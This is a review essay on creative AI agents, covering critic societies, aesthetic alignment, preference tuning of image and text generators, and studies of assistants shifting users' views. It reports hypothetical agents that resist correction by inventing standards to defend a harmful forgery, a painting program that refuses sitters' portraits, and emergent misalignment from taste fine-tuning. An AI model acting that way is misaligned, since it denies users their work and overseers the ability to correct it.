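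This process needs more than one critic. A system with a single critic would mostly repeat that critic's standards, and the critic could keep requesting explanations or giving extreme scores until the system's taste was satisfactory. With many critics, changes in opinion and affinity interact, so no individual can easily predict or control the result. Jennings expects clusters of similar styles to form and shift without any identifiable leader, but says this needs testing.

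The argument is better evidence that no single person is in control than that the agent is in control. A share price also results from many people's decisions and is hard for any one of them to steer, but it has no standards of its own. Jennings's case for autonomy therefore depends on the rules that the agent adds to E_ii, which begin as distorted versions of other people's views.

Autonomy of this kind would also make the agent harder to correct. Under the conditions, no one may tell the system when its standards are acceptable, but an operator who discovered a harmful standard would want to do exactly that. Pride could make correction harder still. If the letter-writing program had won praise for the scientist's forged confession and archivists then explained the harm it did, accepting their view would lower the program's opinion of its proudest work. The program would therefore have an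 incentive to invent a standard by which the forgery was still good.

### Choosing partners with different tastes

Simo Linkola and Otto Hantula's *On Collaborator Selection in Creative Agent Societies* tested a smaller part of the social process, how agents with different standards find others to work with. Each agent made small greyscale pictures and judged them by value and novelty, weighted equally. It calculated value with one of five mathematical measures, such as symmetry or contrast.

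Two agents collaborated by taking turns to evolve the same set of pictures. Each kept a private list of the best pictures it had seen. If the lists had any pictures in common, the pair chose the one with the best combined rank, and the collaboration counted as a success. If the lists had none in common, the collaboration produced nothing.

To choose partners, an agent kept a score, Q, for each of its peers and updated it after seeing new evidence:

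Q ← Q + 0.9 × (r − Q)

In the selfish version, r was how much the agent liked a peer's picture, and in the altruistic version it was how much the peer liked the agent's. If Q was 0.5 and the new evidence was 0.8, Q became 0.77, so recent work counted for far more than old work. Linkola's thesis reports that selfish scores led to better partnerships, though the collaboration procedure may have favoured them.

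The follow-up, Hantula and Linkola, in *Towards Goal-aware Collaboration in Artistic Agent Societies*, let tastes change. It had 16 agents. Half measured a picture's entropy, which depends on how its shades are distributed, and half measured its fractal dimension, which reflects the complexity of its structure. Each agent had a target for its measure and valued pictures that came close to it. In some versions, targets changed at random. In others, agents chose new targets where few pictures existed but good partners seemed available. Some agents could also adopt a temporary target to suit a partner they had chosen. Each version ran 30 times for 200 steps, with these results:

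| How agents chose partners | How targets changed | Successful collaborations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 67.4% |
| By liking for peers' pictures | At random | 83.4% |
| By liking, then adapting to the partner | At random | 93.4% |
| By liking, then adapting to the partner | By choice, preferring nearby targets | 94.7% |
| By liking, then adapting to the partner | By choice, anywhere in the range | 95.4% |

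Adapting did not make the joint pictures worse by the adapting agent's usual standard, probably because that agent had already picked a partner whose work it liked. But choice also divided the society. Mixed pairs of one entropy agent and one fractal agent fell from about 54% of collaborations when pairing was random to about 28% when agents chose and adapted. Part of the higher success rate may therefore reflect agents avoiding those who judged pictures differently, although adaptation also helped the mixed pairs that remained.

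The society in which agents could choose any target had the most agreement but was also the least stable, because the whole group moved together from one target to another. The fractal agents crowded near the top of their range. With the range divided into 20 parts, an average of 4.3 agents shared the same part, compared with 1.2 when targets changed at random. Hantula and Linkola attribute this crowding to the fact that nearly every picture by an entropy agent scored high on fractal dimension, so the fractal agents saw good partners near the top and could not move away from it.

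Linkola suggests that the swings happened because all the agents reconsidered their targets at the same time. Letting them take turns might help, but the designer would have to decide which agent goes first.

### When agents agree with each other

The fractal agents crowded together because of how two formulas happened to relate, although the results alone might suggest that the society had discovered the value of complexity. This is a small example of a shared standard that means nothing to people. Nobody asked a person to look at the pictures, and the 95% success rate means only that pairs of agents usually found something they both ranked highly, not that people would like it.

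Moral standards could form in the same way. Suppose a society of letter-writing programs gave high ratings to documents that other programs could not distinguish from genuine ones. Forgeries would spread, and the historians they deceived would have no say in the ratings.

Agents built on language models start closer to human standards because they learned from human writing. The agents in *Internal vs. External* that voted on their own rules at least gave their reasons in ordinary language. But if the agents all run on one model, they probably share its mistakes, so a unanimous vote may be little more informative than one agent's vote.

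People can also join these societies, and researchers have tried several ways of bringing them in. Saunders and Bown describe a system by MacCallum and colleagues in which internet users' positive and negative responses guided the evolution of music. Botto, an AI artist whose community votes on its pictures, works similarly. Saunders and colleagues describe Ruairi Glynn's installation *Performative Ecologies*, in which dancing robots use face tracking to tell which gestures hold visitors' attention, then share the successful ones. Greenfield and Machado, whose work Andrus and Fulda (2022) summarise, built artificial critics that compare agents' pictures with pictures made by people. *How Can Creativity Occur in Multi-Agent Systems?* (Fujimoto, 2021) proposes that groups of creative agents learn partly by imitating people, so that an artist keeps some control, but it reports no experiment.

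These methods reveal different amounts about what people value. A vote shows approval, at least of the finished work. Attention is weaker evidence, because people also look at things they don't value. Critics trained on human pictures can recognise a resemblance to past art, but they cannot identify what is objectionable in something new.

People's influence also depends on their share of the decision. Suppose one person and 15 agents score a forged letter, and all scores count equally. If the person gives it 0 and every agent gives it 0.9, the average is 0.84, above the 0.7 threshold used for the couplets. In Jennings's system, the person might lose even this small share over time, because agents can come to prefer critics who praise them.

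A human veto would block the forged letter regardless of the average. The spirograph experiment suggests that this might add work, since frequent vetoes there meant more work for the same output. People can also review far fewer artefacts than agents can produce. Self-criticism would reduce the load only if the agents held back the works that people would have rejected, and to do that they must already have learned the human standard. Unless they learned from the veto, the 15 agents would still rate the letter at 0.9 and go on rewarding each other for letters like it.

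## Whether creative agents should share human taste

When creative agents judge each other's work, their standards may drift away from human taste. The philosopher Alice Helliwell thinks some distance from human taste could be good for art. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that people should not want AI to share their aesthetic values completely. Her doctoral thesis, *Art-ificial* (2022), sets out the same argument at length:

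1. The value alignment problem, as people usually frame it, covers human values in general.
2. Human values include aesthetic values as well as moral ones.
3. AI systems may come to value different things in art from the things people value.
4. Work that people dislike at first can turn out to have great aesthetic value, and an AI that always followed current preferences would stop making such work.
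5. People should therefore not want AI to be fully aligned with their aesthetic values.

Helliwell takes her account of alignment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn them from human behaviour. If a machine built this way had painted like Van Gogh in the 1880s, it would have switched to a more popular style because hardly anyone bought the pictures. It would also have abandoned the style of Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, since even his friends reacted to the painting with bafflement and hostility.

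She concludes that AI should share some of the values people hold at a given time, a position the philosopher Martin Peterson calls the moderate value alignment thesis. His strong thesis requires AI to share all of those values, and his weak thesis requires human values to take precedence whenever they conflict with other values. Either of these would require the machine to give up its unpopular paintings.

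Helliwell does want AI to share people's values when it comes to creativity in general. If people saw no value in what an AI made, they might not notice that it had become creative, or that it was using that ability to cause harm. In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#14 Alice Helliwell*, she imagined an AI that learns that people enjoy eating in dark restaurants and permanently damages their sight to make the experience richer.

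### Taste, cruelty and the scope of alignment

Russell's wording supports the first premise, because "human preferences" includes preferences about pictures as well as moral choices. Much of the alignment literature is narrower, though. The review by McKinlay and colleagues, for example, covers only social and ethical values. A designer could likewise align an agent's morals without aligning its taste, if the two can be separated.

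Helliwell doubts that aesthetic value can be separated from moral value. She argues that nobody can draw a clear line between them unless radical autonomists are right that a moral flaw never affects a work's aesthetic value. Moderate autonomists think it only sometimes does. Ethicists hold that a very funny poem that humiliates a disabled child is a worse poem because of the attitude it expresses. Immoralists think a moral flaw can even make a work better. Helliwell mentions Nabokov's *Lolita*, which people admire partly because it wins them over despite its ethical problems.

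A work's artistic and moral qualities can affect each other and still be judged separately. A reader can laugh at a poem that mocks a child and also think that nobody should publish it. A designer could let a program experiment with rhythm, imagery and structure while limiting whom its work may demean. The program would still need to distinguish a poem that mocks a child from a novel that depicts a bully.

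Taste may be harder to separate from morals inside a trained model. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained the language model GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture but recommended nothing harmful. Afterwards, an average of 15.9% of the model's answers to a standard set of test questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, had notably less effect, and a second model showed the same pattern.

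Commenters on Woodruff's research note suggested other explanations. The model may have inferred that it was playing someone who enjoys provoking people. If so, the same tastes expressed with embarrassment might do less damage. The result is a reason to test a model's conduct after changing its taste, but it doesn't show that liking unpopular music leads to bad morals.

### Human and AI judgements of beauty

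Helliwell supports the third premise with two experiments in computer vision. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and a neural network classified it as an ostrich. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but a network that relied on texture more than shape labelled it an elephant.

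Helliwell reasons that a system that relies so heavily on texture to recognise objects may also rely heavily on it to judge art. She also draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's argument that how good a work seems depends on what kind of work one takes it to be. But both networks were classifying objects, not comparing the quality of pictures, so a misclassification is only indirect evidence about taste.

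Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, compared judgements of beauty directly. They took an existing set of responses from 511 people to 347 photographs and put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a nine-point scale, the relationship between the average ratings was

AI rating = 0.97 × human rating + 1.36

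so a photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. The models were more generous, but their average ratings rose almost in step with people's.

People and models also associated beauty with many of the same emotions. Joy and satisfaction went with high ratings, and disgust and disappointment with low ones. Both groups' ratings depended more on liking the subject, or wanting to share the picture, than on composition, light or colour.

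The models and people differed over some emotions that matter in art. The models' beauty ratings rose strongly with awe, while people's ratings were not significantly related to it. Surprise was linked to lower ratings among people, but not among the models. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models associate surprise with novelty, which writers on creativity treat as a merit.

The largest differences concerned the body. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen. The models mostly showed no such link, and associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Language models have no bodies, so this is an extreme case of embodiment distance. Training may also have affected the answers, because Anthropic's published principles for Claude included a preference for responses that did not imply having a body or feelings. The methods also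 differed, as people clicked on a picture of a body while the models gave numbers for seven body parts.

A typical individual's ratings were closer to the models' than to another individual's, but closest to the human average. An average smooths out personal quirks, so this mostly reflects how much people disagree. The models were among the most advanced in June 2025, and newer ones may judge differently. Even so, the study suggests a system trained on human material can come close to average human taste without being trained to judge beauty. Helliwell's third premise describes a possibility, but these models' average ratings give it little support.

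### How image generators learn to please

Developers of image generators have used ratings of beauty both to choose training pictures and to adjust the finished generator. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used tool for choosing training pictures. It converts a picture into numbers that describe its content, and a small neural network uses these to predict a beauty rating from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with the predictor.

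The predictor learned from average ratings, which hide disagreement. A photograph that every rater scores 7 passes a threshold of 6.5. One that half the raters score 10 and the rest score 2 averages 6 and fails. About 60% of the predictor's training pictures came from an online photography contest. The researchers who first collected them had found that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional.

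Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on more than 80,000 works, mostly modern Western art. It scored 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of realistic city scenes, at 6.5 or higher. Only 1 of 762 Picassos scored that high, and none of 479 works by Salvador Dalí or 4,968 abstract paintings did. The largest training set used a threshold of 4.5, which at least half of the Picassos would have passed. But researchers often refine generators on a stricter set with a threshold of 6.5, which would have excluded nearly all the Picassos.

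Developers adjust a finished generator using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of pictures to predict which they will prefer. They then train the generator to produce pictures with higher predicted scores. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, point out that one such model, HPSv3, learned only from pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering makes the data cleaner but removes the cases in which some people like what most people don't.

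### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested how image generators respond when a user wants an unattractive picture. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to include two to four qualities that people usually consider faults, such as harsh lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Ten generators then made one picture from each ordinary caption and another from its altered version.

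The table shows HPSv3's scores for some of them. A low score for the altered request, far below the score for the ordinary one, suggests that the generator did what the user asked.

| Generator | How developers tuned it | Score for the unattractive request | Fall from the ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably for beauty already | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, tuned further for general beauty | 12.8 | 1.1 |
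| Flux Krea | To one team's own taste | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model of its family | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | For general preference | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed-source model | 2.7 | 9.4 |

In about 64% of cases, when DanceFlux was asked for an unattractive picture, the result matched that request no better than its ordinary picture did. Tuning had a less consistent effect on other models. The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion made prettier pictures than its base model, but it didn't follow requests for unattractive ones significantly less often.

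Guo and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify which of two pictures better matched a request for an unattractive image. HPSv3 scored the better match higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, an image-text matching model with no training on preferences, was correct 97% of the time. PickScore, which is trained on preferences, was correct 85% of the time, about the same as GPT-5, so such training doesn't always produce HPSv3's bias. The correct answers came from a language model whose judgments agreed well with those of human judges.

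The result was similar for emotion. When the request was for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time. BLIP selected the angry face 96% of the time, so the task was not especially hard.

Real art also scored poorly on HPSv3. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other supposed faults. HPSv3 scored clean AI pictures of the same subjects an average of 5.9 points higher, even when the prompt described the faults.

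A conference poster for *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026) shows how aligning image generators with a shared taste can weaken political art. Given a prompt for an anti-war picture of a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky, DanceFlux produced a polished image that lost the criticism, while Flux Krea's image kept it. Guo and colleagues worry about "reversed alignment", in which users gradually adjust their taste to what such generators give them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on users.

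They acknowledge that a default which pleases most people is a practical choice. They reply that a generator can have such a default and still follow unusual requests, as Nano Banana did. They want developers to let users control how strongly general preferences affect a picture.

### Unusual requests and unusual taste

Guo and colleagues cite Helliwell's argument, but their experiments support a different conclusion. They want a generator to produce ugly pictures when a user asks for them, which means aligning it more closely with that user, whereas Helliwell wants an AI to be able to make work that people don't yet like. These aims can conflict, because a user who asks for a bleak, blurry photograph of a flooded street and gets a radiant sunset has reason to complain, whether the generator learned to favour sunsets from thousands of raters or developed the taste by itself.

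An agent's own taste suits some jobs better than others. A person who commissions a book cover wants one that fits the book, but a gallery that invites an agent to fill a room may want to be surprised, and the agent can follow its own taste there without overruling anyone.

Most users are more like the person with the book cover. Helliwell accepts this for current tools, and said in the podcast interview that she might want an image generator to match her own taste. She also described an AI that gets bored less easily than people and keeps making nearly the same picture. The AI might find each tiny change fascinating, but she thought people would find such an AI "a bit useless".

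The history of art makes unpopular work look more promising than it is, because people remember Van Gogh, whose work later became popular, and have forgotten most of the painters whose work nobody wanted. An agent that ignored bad reviews would go on making bad pictures as readily as great ones, and somebody would have to look through the thousands it could make each day.

Helliwell suggests that an art-making AI should ignore frowns and poor sales but change its behavior if people try to switch it off. She expects people to try to switch off an AI that kills someone, but not one that makes ugly pictures. But she also said in the interview that if an image generator did something she disliked, she would stop using it or switch it off. An attempt to switch off an AI would then be a poor indication of whether it is dangerous or people just dislike its art.

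The fourth premise also depends on what aesthetic value is. Van der Berg's *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* describes hedonism as the dominant view, though recent critics have challenged it. Hedonism reduces aesthetic value to the value of aesthetic pleasure or experience. If it is right, a picture that nobody could ever find rewarding to look at has no aesthetic value, however original it is. Van Gogh's paintings still support Helliwell's argument because people came to love them. But an AI that painted them would have departed from the taste of its time, not from human taste altogether.

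One of the podcast's hosts raised a similar objection, suggesting that an AI might share people's deeper values, such as beauty, and still make innovative work that broadens their idea of what is beautiful. Helliwell replied that an AI couldn't learn values that people don't yet know they have. If so, the problem is learning taste only from people's current behaviour, and her argument is stronger against Russell's method than against sharing human values as such.

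Helliwell's best existing example of new aesthetic value is the "weirdness" of early AI art. The artist Robbie Barrat trained a program on paintings of nudes, and it produced faceless, melting bodies that viewers found funny or disturbing. Barrat said he loved the strangest ones. These pictures support the claim that AI can give people something new to appreciate. But by Helliwell's own account, the program had simply failed to imitate human painting, and people saw value in the failures. The program only needed to produce varied and unexpected pictures, not to have an unusual taste of its own.

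### Preference training and variety in writing

Language models may be losing this kind of variety. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) examines how post-training affects fiction and reviews earlier evidence that the preference stage reduces variety. It cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to the preference data rather than the original text collection. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who argued that raters systematically favour familiar writing.

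*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories that people and models wrote from the same kind of writing prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and both post-training and larger model size contributed to this. Much as with the photographs, the models had learned the average human story better than the range of human stories. The leading models wrote generic stories that were closer to human stories but varied less from one another.

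*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), an earlier study, reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring variety only among outputs that were good enough to use. Suppose an untuned model writes ten very different stories, of which three make sense, while a tuned model writes ten sensible stories with five distinct plots. The untuned model's stories vary more, but the tuned model gives the reader more usable plots. By this measure, every kind of post-training increased variety in meaning. In creative writing, preference training also increased variety in wording and sentence structure.

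The two findings are compatible because a tuned model can give one user more good stories to choose from than an untuned model, even if its stories are more alike than those written by a group of people. The comparison with people matters more for literature as a whole. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) cites experiments in which AI assistance made individual texts seem more creative but made a group's texts more similar.

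*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* found that making models choose their words more randomly increased variety in those without preference training but did little to restore it in those with it. None of the common remedies it tested brought a meaningful improvement.

Changing the model itself has worked better. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects several responses to a request and trains the model to prefer one that is good and rare over one that is poor and common. This increased the variety of stories by 74.6%, while their quality stayed about the same as with standard methods. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead undoes post-training in selected layers. Across jokes, poems and stories, this raised variety by an average of 42.5% and lowered judged quality by 2.1%.

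Variety alone doesn't make writing creative, so *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models for several qualities, including novelty and surprise. These methods can give readers more to choose from, but they still rely on somebody's standard of quality. In Lanchantin and colleagues' method, a rare story becomes a preferred example only if it scores well, so a scorer with conventional taste would reject an unconventional story that readers might later admire.

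## Whose values count: users, makers and society

Whoever sets the standard of quality for a story generator affects more people than the user who asked for a story. If enough people use the generator, the standard shapes what other writers compete with and what a society reads. Some computational creativity researchers have therefore looked beyond the single agent and considered how creative systems help or harm other people.

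### Creativity as a social good

*The societal and ethical relevance of computational creativity* (Loi, Viganó and van der Plas, 2020) argues that creativity is an ethical good in its own right, and that AI ethics should weigh it against values such as accuracy and explainability. Most proposals for aligning creative agents instead treat ethics as a limit on creativity.

Loi and colleagues define creativity as the production of valuable novelty by any process. This covers natural evolution, which produces new forms of life, and markets, in which new products displace old ones. It also covers what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. They give the example of stable homosexual relationships, whose worth people discovered by living in them rather than by reasoning about them. A person who tries out careers, commitments and versions of themselves is creative in the same sense.

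According to Loi and colleagues, these processes have four features in common:

- Nobody fully directs them. Mutations are blind, and most founders cannot know whether their company will succeed.
- They produce more variety than a rational plan would.
- They are wasteful. Loi and colleagues put the failure rate of start-ups at 90%.
- The damage stays limited, and the whole gains from the failure of its parts. A restaurant that closes still shows other cooks what diners don't want.

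Exploration is wasteful, but people learn from it. They cannot predict the world in the long term, and they don't know in advance which life will suit them. Loi and colleagues conclude that exploration is essential to long-term well-being because it helps people adapt and learn who they are.

They call mainstream AI "anti-creative" because it reduces this exploration. Suppose fifty loan officers follow different hunches, and each sometimes funds an odd business. If every bank switches to the same model, trained on past repayments, no bank funds a kind of business that has no repayment record. The next model then learns from data that lacks such businesses, so the gap grows. Similarly, a recommender system serves a person's current preferences and predicts their future from their past, which makes the person less likely to change. Loi and colleagues call this "identity stagnation".

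Recommending a wider range of books can reduce accuracy. Suppose a reader of crime novels has a 0.9 chance of liking another one and a 0.3 chance of liking a book of poems. On average, they would like 9 books from a list of ten crime novels and 7.8 from a list of eight crime novels and two books of poems. The mixed list is less accurate, but it gives the reader a chance to find out that they like poetry.

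The argument works best where mistakes do little harm. A bad book wastes an evening, but few patients would want their doctor's software to vary the dose for the sake of exploration. The people harmed by an experiment may also not be the ones who gain from it. Unlike a founder who chooses to take a risk, a borrower whom a bank turns down at random has not chosen to take one. Loi and colleagues leave open how to avoid excessive harm.

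They don't argue separately for a conflict with explainability, and such a conflict may be avoidable. For example, visitors could not predict The Painting Fool's mood, which was driven by newspaper articles, but they could learn the reason for it. In *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, Colton, Pease and colleagues call this "accountable unpredictability" and think audiences prefer it to unpredictability that comes from random numbers.

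A more basic objection is that the definition makes almost anything creative. A mutation that protects a bacterium from antibiotics is new and valuable to the bacterium, and a new kind of fraud is valuable to the fraudster. Loi and colleagues could count only what is valuable to humanity, but then people would have to agree on whose benefit matters before they could call anything creative.

The breadth also hides a gap in the argument, because the benefits of evolution, free markets and personal liberty don't show that a program that writes couplets benefits anyone. Loi and colleagues partly address this by separating AI that creates from AI that helps people create. The distinction matters because a program might write excellent couplets while making its users' own verses more alike. Their best point, that AI should leave room for people to choose differently from one another, doesn't depend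 on calling evolution creative.

Some evidence now supports their worry about uniformity. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polished people's writing, the variation in its complexity fell by 21–50%. This finding is about style, whereas the 2020 argument was mainly about decisions.

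### Creativity as a human right

If creativity matters because society learns from it, an individual whose experiments teach nobody anything has a weak claim to protection. A right would protect that person too. Issak, in *Creativity as a Human Right*, looks for such a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using fourteen themes that earlier researchers had found in writing about creativity. She examines five of the Declaration's thirty articles and draws advice for designers from each:

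| Article | What it protects | Advice for creative systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Life, liberty and security of person | Respond to people's expression of suffering and make room for it |
| 18 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Carry forward the spiritual and subconscious side of making art, including its uncertainty and conflicts of value |
| 19 | Freedom of opinion and expression | Involve people through interaction and support individual expression |
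| 22 | Social security, and the economic, social and cultural rights a person needs for dignity and free development | Help people discover and realise a self that keeps changing |
| 27 | Taking part in cultural life, and authors' interests in their work | Reflect both sides of art, making it and witnessing it |

The link to Article 3 is the least obvious. Issak interprets "security of person" as including mental needs, and describes art as a way for people to express what they have suffered. Her main example is slavery in the Americas.

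Advice is specific enough to change a system if some existing system would fail to follow it. By that test, most of this advice is too general. The designer of the couplet program could say that it already involves people, supports expression and helps users discover themselves, and nobody could show otherwise. The advice from Article 3 is more specific, because a program that turned every lament into cheerful verse, or refused to write about grief, would clearly fail to follow it. A designer could test for this with a set of sad requests.

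Article 27 could have led to the most concrete advice. It gives authors a right to protection of the "moral and material interests" in their work, which suggests asking whether the writers of the training texts consented and whether they are credited or paid. Issak quotes the clause but uses it to make a point about the artist as both maker and viewer. The article also gives people a right to take part in cultural life. A designer would therefore have to settle the conflict between a user who wants a picture in a living illustrator's style and the illustrator, who has an interest in stopping it.

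Issak selected articles for their relevance to creativity, so she left out some that limit what creators may do. One of these is Article 12, which protects people from attacks on their honour and reputation. It would matter if the letter-writing program forged a confession by a living scientist.

### Social justice and the values in the tools

Gillian Smith, a games researcher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, started from existing software instead of general principles. In *What Do We Value in Procedural Content Generation?* (2017), she examined programs that generate levels and other video game content, and identified eleven values they commonly promote: accommodation, challenge, conflict-avoidance, democratization, difficulty, efficiency, enjoyment, nostalgia, productivity, subservience and violence.

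Many of these values are visible in how the tools work. A typical level-design tool makes the AI subservient, because the human can lock part of a level so that the AI can't change it, but the AI can't lock anything against the human. Tools presented as saving designers' effort promote efficiency. Violence appears in the games that researchers choose to study, most of which have enemies, weapons or a way for the player to die. Smith suspects that this is largely unintentional, and that researchers use these games partly because the games' software is easy to modify.

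She proposes three contrasting values. Discomfort would mean challenging players' preconceptions instead of always pleasing them. Materiality would connect generators with physical things such as clay, paper and fabric. Reflection would mean helping designers take their time, with a tool that plays devil's advocate, suggests breaks, or deliberately works slowly.

These suggestions are much easier to build than Issak's, and a tool that pauses or argues differs visibly from one that doesn't. They are also easier to object to, since a player who bought a game to relax after work didn't ask for discomfort, and a designer with a deadline may not want a slow tool. Smith says she aims less to promote these particular values than to make researchers aware of the values they already build in.

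In the same year, Smith presented a paper on social justice at the field's annual conference. According to Issak, it covers how researchers' biases enter creative systems. Smith then helped organise the Computational Creativity and Social Justice Workshop (2018). Its call for papers lists three connections between the two subjects. The first is that AI systems, many of them arguably creative, are used to help decide whom the police watch and who can take part in the economy. The second is that art has long criticised society and influenced its values. The third is that the field inherits the biases of the disciplines it grew from, including the underrepresentation of many groups in computer science.

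Others have since taken up parts of this agenda. In *Bias and Creativity*, Loughran (2022) urged the field to consider how hidden biases affect its results. In *Diversity and Representation in ICCC*, Bilwani and Jordanous reviewed six years of conference papers for the gender and culture of their authors and the cultural setting of their systems. Knowing who builds the software helps explain which values it contains, but a more varied group of builders would still disagree about which values to include.

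### Where stakeholders' interests conflict

Colton and colleagues define stakeholders as people who may gain or lose from creative software. They list computational creativity researchers, other AI researchers, funding bodies, psychologists, neuroscientists, artists, critics, journalists, philosophers, educators and the public. They expect these groups to judge creativity in software differently, so they think no single way of presenting a program will suit them all.

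The groups also want different things. Artists worry about losing their jobs. Members of the public have told researchers that a creative computer might be dangerous, that the idea of one cheapens humanity, or that they read poems to connect with another person. Researchers want society to accept creative software. Colton and colleagues admit that early researchers' livelihoods already depended on the premise that machines can be intelligent. Funders have their own priorities, and the European Union spent about €10 million on projects in the field.

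Smith's list of values shows how these interests conflict in one product. A level generator designed for efficiency saves a game studio money, but that money may come from a designer's wages. A tool that lets players make their own levels opens level design to beginners, but Smith notes that critics see such work as unpaid labour for the studio.

At The Painting Fool's exhibition, the researchers' aims conflicted with the visitors'. The researchers wanted people to see the program as a creative individual, so it told sitters which emotion to show and treated them as its tools. When its mood was at its worst, it refused to paint and sent the sitter away. These refusals helped the program seem independent, but the sitters, who were often shocked, didn't get the portraits they had come for.

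Colton and colleagues mostly treat public objections as obstacles to acceptance. They compare their position with that of scientists who had to win people over to Copernicus or Darwin. The comparison is weak because people who rejected those theories were mistaken about facts, whereas a reader who wants poems only from people is not. Some of their advice does respect this reader, such as labelling a computer's poem a "c-poem" so that nobody expects a full human connection. But they also want software to produce stories about how it made its work, and they allow these stories to include fictions, which could mislead the same reader.

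### Whether an assistant's values reach its users

These conflicts would matter less if people ignored a creative program's values. Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether people do, using 180 participants in the United States. Each participant rated their own position on economic policy, automation, or hierarchy in organisations. They then developed one idea alone and another after chatting with GPT-4, which the researchers had told to support one side, support the other, or stay neutral.

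One task was to plan a community garden. A plan scored 10 if it fully supported a clear hierarchy and 0 if it supported a flat organisation. Across all three topics, ideas averaged 7.5 after a chat with an AI that favoured the high end of the scale and 3.7 after a chat with one that favoured the low end. The difference between people working alone, who averaged 5.9, and those with a neutral AI, who averaged 5.5, was not significant.

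People could not tell how much the AI had influenced them. The correlation between how influenced they felt and how much the values in their ideas had changed was almost exactly zero. They also felt less ownership of ideas they developed with AI (2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale) than of ideas they had alone (3.9), whether or not the AI shared their values.

Because people were randomly assigned to an AI, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that an AI partner's values influence people's ideas. On economic policy, however, the two groups produced similar results. GPT-4 also did the scoring, though its scores agreed well with those of three human raters on a sample. The tasks took about five minutes and had no real consequences for the participants, so they may have accepted suggestions they would have resisted when planning a real garden. Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes did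 not ask people about their own values again after the tasks, so a person might have written a hierarchical plan without coming to like hierarchy.

Later work on writing assistants fills that gap. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that after people wrote with an assistant that offered biased completions, the attitudes they reported moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift. A survey straight after the task can't show how long such a change lasts.

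In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions in which an assistant argued that social media was either good or bad for society. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused, typically for two seconds. Many writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began judging the assistant's. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in control because they could edit the result.

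In practice, people may edit AI-written text very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written versions of their political opinions, with instructions to edit them until they were right. They changed the text only 23% of the time, though some of the paragraphs may have needed no changes.

An assistant can influence what people write without expressing an opinion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users more often said that the writing was less creative and not in their voice. Even when the researchers asked a model only to correct grammar, it changed the meaning of essays significantly. Assistants may therefore pass on neutrality as a value,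 although the neutral partner in the brainstorming experiment had no such effect on average scores.

The values an assistant passes on may also come from another culture. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with an AI's help, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday. Earlier research had found that such help made Indian writers' texts more Western. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had obtained by asking GPT-4o fifteen questions from an international survey. On average, seeing the values reduced the AI's share of the text by 20%, in both countries. People who saw the chart alone also wrote more distinctive texts, but those who saw it next to their own values did not.

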